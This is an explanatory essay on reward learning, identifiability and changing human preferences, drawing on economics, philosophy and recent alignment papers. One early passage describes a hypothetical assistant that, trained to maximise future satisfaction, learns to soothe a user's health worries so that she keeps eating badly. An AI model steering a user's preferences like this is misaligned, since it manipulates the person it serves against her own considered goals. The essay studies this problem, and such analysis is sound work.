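# Can the right objective for an AI be identified from formal structure alone when human preferences change?

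## The question and the terms it is asked in

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. A system that acts for someone needs an objective, a quantity to maximize, and researchers have mostly hoped to derive it from that person's preferences. The usual methods assume those preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which they change. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget her earlier request and help her order fast food.

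Which Alice should the assistant serve? The earlier Alice foresaw this request and asked to be protected from it, so an assistant that gives in the first time she is hungry hasn't helped her. The later Alice can say that it is her dinner and that people are allowed to change their minds. From the outside, her request looks the same whether it is a lapse she will regret by morning or a considered decision that she had been worrying too much.

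Companies that ship assistants need some working answer. Under the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, an instruction lapses when a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it. The later Alice therefore gets her burger, even though her first instruction was meant to outlast the second. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask for judgement instead. The model should weigh the person's immediate desires and final goals, and respect their autonomy while caring about their long-term wellbeing. These considerations conflict in Alice's case, because her immediate desire is the burger, her final goal is health, and autonomy favours whichever Alice one takes to be speaking for herself. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026),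 a paper on assistants that build up a profile of their user, argues that a permissible present instruction should govern even when it departs from the profile, though the assistant may use the history to check whether the change is intentional.

The Alice case could arise in practice, since people now talk to AI assistants over months. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well models keep up with a user over that span. It scores them on finding the user's current preference in a history where later events have made earlier statements outdated. This is a sensible thing to measure, but it assumes an answer to the Alice question, which is that the newest preference is the one to act on.

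Carroll and colleagues extend the story in a way that makes this answer look worse. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it may have learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she keeps eating badly, and she ends up really content and approves of how the assistant treated her. The Alice who made the original request might have been horrified by this outcome.

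An assistant with a perfect record of everything Alice ate, said and regretted could learn a good deal, such as whether her Friday cravings usually pass by Saturday. It is much less clear that it could determine from the record which of her changing preferences it ought to serve. Stating that doubt exactly requires some terms.

### A decision problem in four rows

We first assume that Alice's preferences don't change. Each evening her assistant orders either groceries or a burger, and her kitchen is either empty or full. If the kitchen is empty, groceries arrive too late to cook that night, so she eats toast, but she can have a proper meal from the next evening on. If the assistant orders a burger, any food in the fridge goes off.

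| Kitchen tonight | Assistant orders | Kitchen tomorrow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | groceries | full | 1 |
| full | groceries | full | 6 |
| empty | burger | empty | 3 |
| full | burger | empty | 3 |

The condition of the kitchen is the *state*, the order is the *action*, and the move from one evening's state to the next is the *transition*. The last column is the *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step (state, action, next state). A higher number means the step is better in someone's judgment, here Alice's. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "always order groceries". States, actions, transitions and reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard mathematical model of decisions made over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

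The agent's task in an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, H is the number of steps, and E is the average over whatever chance may do while the agent follows the policy. Over three evenings that start with an empty kitchen, ordering burgers every time earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Ordering groceries every time earns 1 + 6 + 6 = 13, and nothing beats it. (For one evening alone the burger wins, 3 to 1.) Now suppose that deliveries to an empty kitchen fail one evening in five and leave it empty, with toast still worth 1. The grocery policy then earns 11.8 on average, which is still ahead. Where a problem has no last step, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a number between 0 and 1, so that the endless sum stays finite.

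### Getting the last column from a person

*Reward learning* means estimating Alice's reward function, which the assistant is not given, from evidence such as her choices or her stated goals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a wide range of such evidence can be modelled as the person picking an option from a set, where each option stands for some behaviour of the machine.

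In a comparison, the set of options has two members, and the person picks the better of two possible runs of the machine. In a demonstration, Alice does the ordering herself for a few weeks, and the learner treats what she did as her choice from everything she could have done. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The set of options is implicit here, so the learner can get it wrong. If the grocer was shut on the evening Alice ordered a burger, her order doesn't show that she preferred it to vegetables. A designer can also write down a reward function. Jeon and colleagues treat this *proxy reward*, which may differ from the one the designer intended, as a choice from all the reward functions the designer might have written, and they take it to stand for the behaviour it would produce. Switching a robot off also counts as evidence, since the person could have let it continue.

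People do not always pick what they value most, so the learner needs a model of their slips. The standard one is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × value):

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value), summed over all the options.

β measures how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows very large, the chooser almost always picks one of the best options, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function, which must value the chosen option at least as highly as every other. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy (least committal) description of a person whose choices are, on average, within a certain margin of the best, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

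Suppose Alice is ordering for herself, with an empty kitchen and three evenings left. If she starts with groceries and orders well after that, she gets 13 in total. If she starts with a burger and then orders well, she gets 3 + 1 + 6 = 10. With β = 1, the model gives groceries a probability of e¹³ / (e¹³ + e¹⁰), about 95%; with β = 0.5, it gives about 82%. "Value" here includes everything that follows from the choice. If Alice thought only of tonight's dinner, she would compare 1 with 3 and, with β = 1, order groceries about 12% of the time.

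The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that Alice values a home-cooked dinner 3 points more than a burger or 3 points less. With β = 1, each time she chooses the home-cooked dinner over the burger, the odds on the first hypothesis go up by a factor of e³, about 20. After ten such choices in a row, the learner is almost certain that she prefers the home-cooked dinner. If she then chooses the burger ten times, the odds return to exactly even, even though her choices were perfectly consistent within each run of ten. This happens because the model allows for Alice making mistakes but not for her preferences changing.

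### "Identifiable" and "formal structure"

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) assumes unlimited data in order to isolate the errors that more data cannot fix. If R\* is the person's true reward function, and f(R\*) is everything that a given kind of data would reveal about it in the long run, then a sensible learner ends up with some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). If R\* is the only reward function that meets this condition, it is *identifiable* from that kind of data. If others meet it too, no amount of the same data can distinguish them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same infinite-data standard to noisy choosers as well. A learner that sees only Boltzmann-rational behaviour cannot distinguish two reward functions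 that lead to the same choice probabilities.

If the 6 in the table were a 7, for example, always ordering groceries would still be the best policy. A faultless Alice would therefore place the same orders under either table, and an observer couldn't learn which table is hers however many times they watched those three evenings. If Alice were noisy and the observer knew her β, the observer could eventually tell, because the gap between groceries and a burger on the first evening would grow from 3 points to 4 and she would make mistakes slightly less often. Identifiability always depends on the kind of data and on what the observer already assumes about the person.

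Failing to identify a reward function often does no harm. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the goal is only to find the best policy, a learner can use any candidate that has the same best policies as the true reward function. For example, an assistant that mistook Alice's 6 for a 7 would still order the right dinners.

*Formal structure* is what remains of a model when the names and stories are removed: its states, actions, transitions and reward values. If we drop the words "kitchen" and "burger" and call the states A and B and the actions 1 and 2, the four rows keep the same structure. They could also describe a person deciding each evening whether to go for a run. Someone unfit hates the run (1), someone fit loves it (6), the sofa is worth 3 to both, and a night on it undoes the training. The best policy over three evenings is the same in both stories, because expected total reward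 depends only on the transitions and the reward values. This is convenient when there is one fixed reward function, because one can solve the problem without knowing what it is about.

### Three separate questions

The hope of reading an AI's objective off a person runs together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Does the behaviour of a rational person fix that person's reward function?
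2. Does the behaviour of a fallible person fix it?
3. If one knew every reward function a person could have, would that fix what the AI should maximise?

When a person is rational, the observer knows how their preferences determine their actions and is uncertain only about the preferences. The puzzle of the 6 and the 7 is an example.

If Alice is fallible, the observer has to work out both what she wants and how she gets from that to an order, which researchers call her *planner*. Suppose she orders a burger with an empty kitchen and three evenings ahead of her. She may like burgers best, or she may prefer home cooking but consider only tonight, like the Alice who buys groceries 12% of the time. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing reward learning may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people want clickbait because they click on it. They note that the Boltzmann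 model is the one researchers use most, but call it "clearly wrong" as an account of human feedback.

The question about known reward functions assumes that nothing is hidden. Suppose Alice's preferences change again, and the later Alice has her own column in the table, the same as before except that a burger is now worth 8. Over three evenings, the earlier Alice scores the all-groceries policy at 13 and the all-burger policy at 9, while the later Alice scores them at 13 and 24. Someone who knows both columns exactly knows what each Alice wants from these dinners but still has no objective for the assistant. Averaging the scores favours burgers, 16.5 to 13, but averaging is a decision to count the two Alices equally and to treat a point on one scale as worth a point on the other. Using only the newest column is also a decision. Even if behaviour did determine the reward function, for rational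 and fallible people alike, it would provide at most the columns, and the assistant would still need a rule for using them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements shifted between sessions. It asks whether an AI should follow their latest preferences, earlier ones or some combination, and answers that it depends on why they shifted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that alignment is underdetermined until someone assumes which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

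Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of a person's reward functions and of how these change, and still find no neat resolution. They take this as a sign that the problem comes from preference change itself and would remain even if we understood the person completely. They also argue that two situations can share one mathematical model of changing preferences and still call for opposite behaviour. If that is right, whatever decides between the two Alices may lie in the part of the story that the formal structure leaves out.

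## Changing tastes in economics and philosophy, 1953 to 2019

Economists faced the problem of the two Alices long before anyone built an AI assistant. They judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is hard to do if those preferences change. Most of them assumed that preferences stay fixed. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman defending this as a division of labour, in which psychologists explain where wants come from and economists work out what follows from them.

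In *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953), John Harsanyi considered how to judge whether someone is better off after his tastes change. Suppose a man used to drink beer and like it best, and now drinks wine and likes that best. If his old and new tastes both favoured wine, he would clearly be better off. But his old taste favoured beer, so one has to compare the satisfaction beer gave him then with the satisfaction wine gives him now. A preference ordering can't do this, because it ranks drinks for a man with given tastes, and two such rankings have no common unit. The comparison is of the same kind as asking whether one person enjoys wine more than another enjoys beer.

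Harsanyi thought such comparisons were possible. *The Homeless Observer* (2010), a history of his early work, describes his approach in this period as centred on empathetic understanding, in which an observer imagines being in someone else's position. In a 1955 paper Harsanyi argued that the observer must imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. This assumes that upbringing, physique and experience cause differences in taste, and that they do so by the same psychological laws in everyone. That assumption may well be true, but the man's choices of drink are not evidence for it.

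### A reversal with no change of taste

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people keep to their own plans when nothing unexpected happens. In his model, a person on day τ values a plan at

Σ λ(t − τ) × u(t), summed over the days t,

where u(t) is the pleasure of day t and λ is a weight that depends only on how far off that day is. (Strotz used continuous time and an integral.)

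Say a person can have a treat worth 6 on Wednesday or one worth 9 on Thursday. The person gives a pleasure a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.6 if it comes tomorrow, 0.5 if it comes in two days and 0.45 if it comes in three. On Monday, Wednesday's treat is worth 6 × 0.5 = 3 and Thursday's is worth 9 × 0.45 = 4.05, so the person plans to wait. On Wednesday, that day's treat is worth 6 and Thursday's is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so the person takes Wednesday's treat.

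This person's choice changes between Monday and Wednesday only because the date does. The treats are worth 6 and 9 throughout, and the weights are the same function of distance. An observer might well conclude that the person's tastes had changed, and a real change of taste could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the weights are multiplied by 0.8 for each day of delay, and the value of Wednesday's treat rises from 6 to 8 by Wednesday. On Monday the person prefers Thursday's treat, 4.61 to 3.84, and on Wednesday they prefer Wednesday's, 8 to 7.2. Seeing the same switch every week would make a chance change of taste less likely, but it wouldn't rule out a taste that rises whenever a treat comes close.

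Strotz proved that plans stay consistent in general only if λ(t) = kᵗ, with k constant. Each day then counts k times as much as the day before it, so the relative weights of two days don't change as they get closer. He distinguished how far away a day is from its calendar date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason doesn't grow stronger just because the date approaches.

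People who foresee their own reversals can bind themselves in advance, which Strotz called precommitment, or plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. His epigraph, from the *Odyssey*, illustrates precommitment. Ulysses asks his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and Alice's first request to her assistant is much the same. Strotz supposed that childhood training makes some people truly discount at a constant rate, while others only learn to behave as if they did. The two groups look alike until someone offers them a way to bind their future conduct, which only the second group will want. An observer can therefore sometimes tell two explanations apart by offering the right choice.

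Knowing which explanation is correct doesn't settle which of a person's selves should decide. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest living brother divides each year's proceeds, and everyone knows that he will die next and the next oldest will take over. It makes little sense to say that "the consumer" should decide in such a family, and Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should determine what they get, has no meaning for choices over time.

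Strotz suggested letting Mr Smith commit himself to a division between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970, provided the commitment began a couple of years ahead, so that no immediate pleasure would be tempting him. This seems sensible, but it means trusting the Mr Smith who is at a distance from temptation over the one who faces it. Strotz thought the ethical issues remained "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

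### Improvement by small steps

In Strotz's basic model, what people consume does not change what they enjoy. *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (von Weizsäcker, 1971) allows consumption to change tastes. As Albert and Hahnel explain his proposal, one pattern of consumption is better than another if a person can get from the other to it in a finite series of steps, each of which feels like an improvement when they take it.

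The economist Robert Pollak objected with the case of a smoker. A non-smoker would rather not smoke at all than smoke three packs a day. But he might choose half a pack over nothing, then, once used to that, a pack over half a pack, and so on until he smokes three. Each step passes von Weizsäcker's test, but Pollak was unwilling to conclude that the man had ended up better off. Pollak thought that someone who would take the small steps but refuse the large one had failed to understand how habits form. At the end of his paper, von Weizsäcker had also raised the test of whether a person would agree to the change if they took full account of its effect on their later tastes. Pollak rejected this test, mainly because it fitted badly with a theory in which people ignore that effect.

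Jon Elster, a social theorist who wrote on changing preferences through the 1970s and 1980s, illustrated a similar worry with an imaginary walk, in a passage Albert and Hahnel quote. The walker only ever goes downhill, but each step changes the contours of the land, so a place that was above him may later be below him. One can't say where he could end up without knowing how each step changes the land.

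von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, supplied a rule for this. Preferences are *adaptive* if people rate what they have more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they had something else. He argued informally that with such preferences a series of improvements would not return to its starting point. He then took this as his formal assumption and proved that, under some technical conditions, all patterns of consumption can be ranked by which can be reached from which. von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, derived the absence of circles from adaptive preferences instead of assuming it, and argued that welfare economics with changing tastes is possible *only* if preferences are adaptive.

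Suppose someone longs for the country whenever they live in town and for the town whenever they live in the country. Each move is an improvement by the tastes they have when they make it. But if each move costs a little money, they will eventually be back in the same house and poorer.

But the theorem doesn't answer Pollak. The smoker's tastes are adaptive, since he comes to value whatever amount he is used to smoking. He can move up the ranking without going in a circle and still ruin his lungs. Von Weizsäcker held that utilities under different tastes are not comparable, and he did not claim that the mathematics alone made a higher position better. He added an axiom, which he called a minimal "meta-preference", so that a path of improvements could count as progress.

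Elster distrusted adaptive preferences. Mongin's *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991) sets out the distinction behind this. A "thin" theory of rationality requires only that a person's beliefs, desires and actions be consistent with each other. Elster wanted a "broad" theory that also required the desires to be autonomous, which depends on how the person came to have them. In the standard example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox is consistent and no longer frustrated, but Elster denied that this made the loss of the grapes harmless, since the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them. Adaptation makes von Weizsäcker's ranking possible, but Elster saw it as a reason to discount some of the preferences the ranking rests on.

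Donald Bruckner's reply, *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that many preferences formed in this way are rational and worth pursuing. An injured dancer who comes to love teaching has adapted to what was available, but it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really want to teach. Bruckner separated good cases from bad by whether the person endorses the preference. This test works well for the dancer but is less convincing for someone whose circumstances have also shaped their standards of endorsement. The same difficulty arises in later work on acceptable nudges and second-order preferences.

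### Could tastes be fixed after all?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to remove the problem by denying that tastes change in ways that matter to economists. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined.

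Stigler and Becker explained why people listen to more good music the more they have heard, without assuming that their tastes change. They treated the listener as producing "music appreciation" from time and skill. Listening builds skill, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. Heroin has the opposite effect. Past use reduces a person's capacity to produce euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If the person's demand for euphoria is insensitive enough to this increase, they take more heroin while getting less euphoria, even though their underlying taste hasn't changed.

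This account would be hard to refute, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each hour of listening to music means giving up 1 unit of other pleasures, and that t hours a week are worth 2√t to the listener. The best choice is one hour, which maximizes 2√t − t. A year later, the same person listens for four hours, which is the best choice if t hours are now worth 4√t. One explanation is that the person's liking for music has doubled. Another is that they always valued appreciation, M, at 2√M, but their skill rose from 1 to 4, so t hours now produce 4t units of appreciation instead of t. Since 2√(4t) = 4√t, both explanations predict the same number of hours, whatever the listener has to give up for each one. To tell them apart, an observer would need to measure appreciation directly, and nobody sells or meters it.

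Specific versions of the theory can fail. Stigler and Becker predicted that a tax would have little effect on addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods and a large effect on their use of beneficially addictive ones. But if the data contradicted this, an economist could keep tastes fixed and try another kind of skill or another hidden cost. Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis could not be proved directly, that the choice between the two views depended on which was more productive for analysis, and that their hypothesis was "trivial" in that it only recommended applying standard economic logic as far as possible. The theory as a whole is a modelling choice, and possibly a good one. Economists have often made similar choices since. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, found that they have mostly dealt with evidence of unstable preferences by adding arguments to the utility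 function.

Pollak and Michael Wachter had already identified a weakness in this kind of model in a 1975 paper. The "price" of something a household produces for itself can depend on the household's own tastes, particularly when one activity produces two things at once. In Stigler and Becker's music example, an hour of listening gives enjoyment now and skill for later. The skill is worth more to someone who expects to want a lot of music, so the price of appreciation today partly reflects how much that person likes music, even though prices were supposed to replace tastes in the model.

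Pollak also thought that market behaviour was the wrong kind of evidence about welfare. Albert and Hahnel report that he distinguished what people prefer given their history from what they would prefer if they could choose their history too. A smoker's purchases are evidence only of the first kind of preference, but whether it is better to be a contented smoker or a contented non-smoker depends on the second.

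Whether one describes tastes as fixed or changing matters a good deal for welfare. Stigler and Becker concluded that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. This follows if tastes are fixed, because there is only one set of tastes to judge by. If heroin changes what the person wants, there are at least two sets, and the conclusion needs an argument about which should count. Discounting raises the same issue. Strotz described his person who waits on Monday and gives in on Wednesday as having constant tastes. Stigler and Becker described such discounting as an alleged shift in tastes as a date approaches, and said that stable preferences imply no discounting. Economists could agree on what the person did and still disagree about whether the person's tastes had changed.

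### Which self should decide?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared two theories of what a person has reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, you should make your life as a whole go as well as possible, giving equal weight to all its parts. According to the present-aim theory, you should do what best achieves your current aims.

Parfit challenged the self-interest theory with an example about past desires. He supposes that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not he would later stop wanting it, but that he now has no such desire. Most people would say he has no reason to write poems. But if a future desire gives me a reason today because it will be mine, it is unclear why a past desire doesn't, since it was mine too. One might reply that he can ignore the old desire because he has changed his mind about what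 is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a young idealist who expects to grow cynical could ignore his future desires because he thinks they will rest on a mistake.

Another of Parfit's examples closely resembles Alice's case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. His wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it. We can use the present-aim theory to work out what the young man and the middle-aged man each have reason to want from her, but not which of them she should obey.

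A rule of making the choice that the later self will be glad of cannot always decide between two options. Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), considered a person who knows that they will prefer to be unmarried if they marry, and married if they stay unmarried, so neither choice satisfies the rule. If the preferences are reversed, the person will be glad of whichever choice they make, and both choices satisfy it.

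In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His happiness is some evidence that he chose well, but it is also what he had feared. Ullmann-Margalit called a decision "opting" if it changes a person's core beliefs and desires, can't be undone, and is made knowingly, and if the rejected alternative continues to cast a shadow. She argued that ordinary rational choice doesn't apply to such a decision, because the person judges it by different standards before and after.

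L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) added a problem about knowledge. Some experiences teach you something you could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what you care about. Having a first child may do both. On Paul's account, someone without children doesn't know what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't assign it a value or apply the standard rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Paul suggested that people might choose or decline such an experience according to whether they want to discover who they would become.

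### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is the most systematic attempt to keep decision theory going in these conditions. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. Each has its own utilities, and the person choosing combines them in a weighted average:

value of an option = Σ (weight of a self × that self's utility for the option), with weights that add up to 1.

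In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer, knowing that the job she takes will change her values. The numbers here are invented utilities, one that she assigns to each career now and one that she would assign to it after taking it.

| Career | Present Aneri | Later Aneri in that career | Weights ½ and ½ | Weights ¼ and ¾ |
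|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Conservation | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, Aneri should go into conservation. If her later self gets three quarters of the weight, she should join the police. Equal weights can be defended because they treat the two sets of values as having equal claims. Weights of ¼ and ¾ can also be defended if she expects to keep her present values for ten more years and hold the later ones for thirty, because they then count each year equally. The recommendation changes when the present self's weight passes ⅜, and we can't determine from the table whether the weight should be above or below that. Pettigrew discusses reasons for giving more or less weight to particular selves, but leaves room for people to weight them differently.

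The calculation also needs the comparability that Harsanyi assumed. If the weights stay equal but we have measured the later selves on the wrong scale and should double their numbers, the police career scores (3 + 18) / 2 = 10.5 and conservation scores (8 + 12) / 2 = 10. Aneri should then join the police, even though no self's preferences have changed.

Paul's objection applies to the column for the later Aneri. If police work is a transformative experience, the present Aneri can't know that her later self would give it a 9. Pettigrew replies that she doesn't need to know, because she can be uncertain about her future utilities just as she is about the weather. She can use other people's reports about the job to decide how likely each possible value is, then average over the possibilities, so a 9 in the table might stand for an even chance of 6 or 12.

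Paul responds that a person who decides this way gives up something important. If you rely on statistics about other people to choose a life you can't imagine from the inside, you would be alienated from your own choice. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are only evidence about what Aneri herself would value, and that her choice can be fully her own when she learns about her values this way. Pettigrew seems right about the arithmetic. Paul may still be right that the decision lacks something, though it is harder to say why that would make it irrational. Better evidence about the later Aneri would make the numbers in her column more accurate, but it wouldn't settle how much weight the present Aneri should give them.

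The writers here who try to rank lives under changing tastes disagree about much else, but each adds a premise that doesn't follow from the facts about preferences. Harsanyi's is a common scale, von Weizsäcker's is an axiom about improvement, Elster's is autonomy, Bruckner's is endorsement and Pettigrew's is a set of weights. Philosophers call such a premise, about what counts as better or as a mistake, a *normative assumption*. Stigler and Becker seem to manage without one, but only by describing each person as having a single set of tastes throughout. Several of the candidate AI objectives that Carroll and colleagues examined in 2024 resemble one of these positions, and anyone who adopts such an objective also adopts its normative assumption.

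## What choices reveal about a rational agent's rewards, 2000 to 2026

Suppose that Alice's tastes never change and that she always orders the dinners that suit her best. Even in this easy case, her orders don't determine her reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, because if Alice doesn't care what happens, any order is optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever she orders and 0 for anything else fits just as well, though neither reward function explains much about her choices.

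Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding criteria for choosing among the candidates. Their algorithms look for a reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. This rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere, but nothing in Alice's orders shows that she would be much worse off ordering something else, and she may be close to indifferent.

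### Potential shaping

Two reward functions can both be perfectly sensible and still lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described the main way of constructing such pairs in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its *potential*, and change the reward for each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This change is *potential shaping*. At each step the agent pays the potential of the state it leaves and receives the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a long run these payments cancel, because the step at time t adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) to the total and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does.

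Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays best by the same margin.

We can try this on Alice's kitchen, with no last evening and γ = ½. Let the potential be 0 for an empty kitchen and 6 for a full one.

| Kitchen tonight | Order | Kitchen tomorrow | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
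|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | groceries | full | 1 | 1 + 3 − 0 = 4 | 7 | 7 |
| empty | burger | empty | 3 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| full | groceries | full | 6 | 6 + 3 − 6 = 3 | 12 | 6 |
| full | burger | empty | 3 | 3 + 0 − 6 = −3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The original 12, for example, is 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, from cooking every night. The original 7 is tonight's toast plus half of that 12. With either set of rewards, groceries are worth 0.5 more than the alternative when the kitchen is empty and 5.5 more when it is full.

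The two reward columns describe quite different people, though both order groceries every night. The Alice with the original rewards puts up with toast because she loves to cook. The Alice with the shaped rewards most enjoys the evening when groceries arrive, likes cooking no more than she likes a burger, and hates letting food go off.

### What noisy choices add

If Alice sometimes makes mistakes, an observer can also learn how strongly she favours each order. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, Alice orders groceries 62% of the time when her kitchen is empty and 99.6% of the time when it is full. These percentages rule out the zero reward, under which she would order each dinner half the time. They don't distinguish the cook from the woman who loves deliveries, because the margins are the same for both.

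Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' models with those used in machine learning. In the economists' version, Alice makes no mistakes, but each evening every option gets a small random bonus that she feels and the observer doesn't see, such as a sudden wish for chips. A common machine-learning version has no random bonuses and instead gives the agent an extra reward for varying its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same choice probabilities if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution. In that case, a record of Alice's orders can't show which model is true of her.

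How much such a record can show is the subject of a theorem that Kang credits to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, writing in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Assume that the observer knows the transitions, the discount factor and the noise level, and that rewards depend on the state and the action. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ then lead to the same choice probabilities if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

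R₂(s, a) − R₁(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for every state s and action a.

Noisy but otherwise optimal behaviour in one environment determines the reward function only up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so across all states they give only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state's potential.

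For Alice, that means four rewards but only two observed probabilities, which leaves two unknowns. One is the general level of her rewards, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change her choices. The more important one is how the appeal of ordering groceries divides between tonight and having a full kitchen tomorrow, since her orders reveal only the sum of the two.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the choice probability is one of the reward functions that fit, and it is especially easy to find. If Alice orders groceries 62% of the time when her kitchen is empty, the reward for that order would be log 0.62, about −0.48. With these rewards every state is worth the same to her, so she has no reason to plan. An observer could therefore mistake a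 far-sighted Alice for someone who considers only the present.

These rewards fit her behaviour at any discount factor, which helps explain why van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known instead of estimating it from choices. They also fix the noise level by convention, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Such conventions are harmless for a single reward function, but the choice of scale and zero point can matter when adding up the rewards of several selves.

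### Ways to narrow the set

Economists usually assume that in every state they already know the reward of one action, called the *anchor*. Suppose the observer knows that a burger is worth 3 to Alice whatever the state of her kitchen. This rules out the shaped rewards in the table, where a burger with a full fridge is worth −3, and every other candidate except the original.

Kang gives a proof that amounts to a recipe:

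1. In each state, the ratios of the choice probabilities give the difference in value between each action and the anchor.
2. The anchor's known reward gives an equation that involves only the values of the states, and this equation has exactly one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of the future from the value of each action leaves its immediate reward.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing an average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough to identify the rewards from choices. An anchor is the special case in which the reference policy always takes one action. A researcher might instead require the rewards in each state to add up to zero.

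Kang describes the anchor as a normalization, meaning that it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. That seems right if the aim is to predict Alice's orders in the same kitchen, where any reward function that fits will do. But if someone reads the recovered numbers as facts about what Alice enjoys, the anchor becomes a factual claim about her, and it may be false, since she might feel terrible about wasted food.

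A second environment can supply the missing information without an anchor. On the night before Alice moves out, tomorrow's kitchen no longer matters to her, so she compares only tonight's rewards. If her kitchen is empty and she has the original rewards, she orders groceries about 12% of the time, like the Alice who thought only of tonight's dinner. If she has the shaped rewards, she compares 4 with 3 and orders groceries 73% of the time. After watching enough of these nights, an observer could tell which rewards she has.

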